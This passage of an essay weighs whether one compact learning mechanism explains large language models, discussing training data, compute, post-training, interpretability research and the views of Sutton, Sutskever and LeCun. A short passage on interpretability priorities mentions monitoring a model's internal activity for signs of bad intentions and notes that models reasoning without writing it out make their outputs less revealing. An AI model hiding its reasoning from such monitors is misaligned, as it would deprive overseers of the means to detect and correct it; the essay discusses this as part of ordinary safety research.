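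A supporter can add that the single mechanism was never supposed to produce a mind without learning. At 16 bits each, Chinchilla's parameters take up about 1.1 trillion bits, almost all of which came from training rather than from a programmer. This matches Schmidhuber's remark that a few lines could be the start of something enormous, except that a language model does not rewrite its own learning algorithm.

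The scaling results also fit this reading. The largest GPT-3 model could do arithmetic that smaller versions of the same network mostly failed at. If each skill needed its own mechanism, we would expect a larger network to improve only at what the smaller ones could already do.

### The case that it was not

Most of the information in a language model comes from people. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or around a trillion words, which is roughly 10,000 times as much language as a child hears by the age of 13 (fewer than 100 million words). That text already contained the results of several thousand years of thinking, sorted into explanations, worked examples and arguments. Perhaps the mechanism is general only in that it can absorb almost anything people have written down. If so, Hanson's claim that ability comes mostly from content would be nearly right.

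Compute is the second dependency. A chip that performed 100 trillion operations per second would have needed about 190 years to train Chinchilla, and the largest models now use far more compute. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview covered in 龙's Chinese report *谷歌CEO最新访谈* that the company's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that Google's most advanced models could use the chips. Large neural networks have not confirmed that a few people with little money can build a general intelligence.

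Next-token prediction is also only the first stage. A model trained only this way continues text, so it may answer a question with a list of further questions. Companies then train it on examples of good answers, people's judgements of its replies, and many problems with checkable solutions. They add tools such as web search, a place to run code, and software that keeps notes during long tasks. Each addition looks like a separate mechanism, and some matter a great deal, as the effect of preserved reasoning on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score showed. Goertzel could fairly describe the result as a collection of parts, although they are much more loosely connected than he wanted.

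Epoch AI's finding is awkward for the single-mechanism view in another way. If reinforcement learning had strengthened one general faculty, every ability that uses it should have improved. Instead, progress sped up most clearly in the subjects that companies trained for. This evidence is only suggestive, because some of the acceleration may have spread to subjects that are hard to measure.

The objection about data is the strongest of these, because it concerns what the mechanism can do alone. The objection about extra stages is weaker, because people also need schools, notebooks and calculators, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. On balance, the networks support a modest version of the view, in which one compact learning method can produce most of a broad set of skills when it learns from a vast record of human thought, but not the version in which a small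 program works most of this out for itself.

### A method without an explanation

Large language models were developed by a different route from the ones the early researchers had in mind. Hutter started from a definition of intelligence, Hawkins started from a theory of the cortex, and Yudkowsky wanted deep insight before anyone built anything. The engineers who built language models had a translation system, a way of adjusting parameters that dates from the 1980s or earlier, and a curve from which they could predict that larger models would perform better. They discovered a procedure for making capable systems, which is closer to Clune's idea of a process that produces intelligence than to an equation for intelligence.

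The learning algorithm for a large neural network is short and well understood, but the mechanisms it produces are neither. The home page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's collection of research on its models, says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Interpretability researchers try to break a network into components with a recognisable function, such as detecting a curve or tracking the subject of a sentence, and to trace how these components interact.

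The most ambitious form of this work has become a lower priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of bad intentions. One reason is that the work has become more urgent, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

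Some researchers think the networks are more orderly than they look. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire. He re-examined an old image-recognition network in which one unit responded to both cars and cats, which had seemed a sign of hopeless tangling. He now thinks the unit detects a V shape that cars and cats share. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

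This leaves a gap in both sides' arguments. A trained network might use a few general mechanisms for everything, which would support Hutter's view, or it might contain thousands of specialized ones assembled by training, which would resemble Minsky's society of agents. A good explanation of one unit in an old image network isn't enough to show which is true. Until somebody can describe a large part of a capable model, the success of language models is only weak evidence about what intelligence consists of, although it is evidence about how to make it.

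### Sutton, Sutskever and LeCun on what is missing

Several prominent researchers think scaling language models will not be enough. Sutton is one of them, although admirers of the models often quote his essay. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that the models imitate what people say and have no real goal, since predicting a token changes nothing in the world. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models. By the reasoning in his essay, human text is a form of built-in human knowledge, and it will eventually run out.

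Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel two months later that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest. He would expect another student, who does nearly as well after 100 hours of practice, to have the better career.

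Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs. He thinks that an intelligent system needs a world model to predict what will happen next in its surroundings, including the results of its own actions. Most of the detail in a video is unpredictable, so he wants networks to predict a simplified description instead of every pixel. He set out a full design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), with six modules for functions such as perception, memory and choosing actions.

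Events in 2026 somewhat weakened Sutton's point about imitation, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems does give a model a goal, and copying people could not have produced a proof that no person had found. His point about continual learning from experience is largely separate. Sutskever's complaint has held up better. Gains have stayed concentrated near the subjects that companies train for, and Lindsey reports that training meant to shape a model's character "often generalizes poorly". The visual errors that Kelly and colleagues found fit LeCun's view that text is a poor guide to the physical world, though the best models got only 2% to 4% of questions wrong on a single try.

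The three also disagree about what kind of thing is missing. Sutton and Sutskever, like Byrnes, are looking for a better general way to learn, so they remain close to the single-mechanism view but think the field has the wrong mechanism. LeCun's six modules put him closer to Goertzel.
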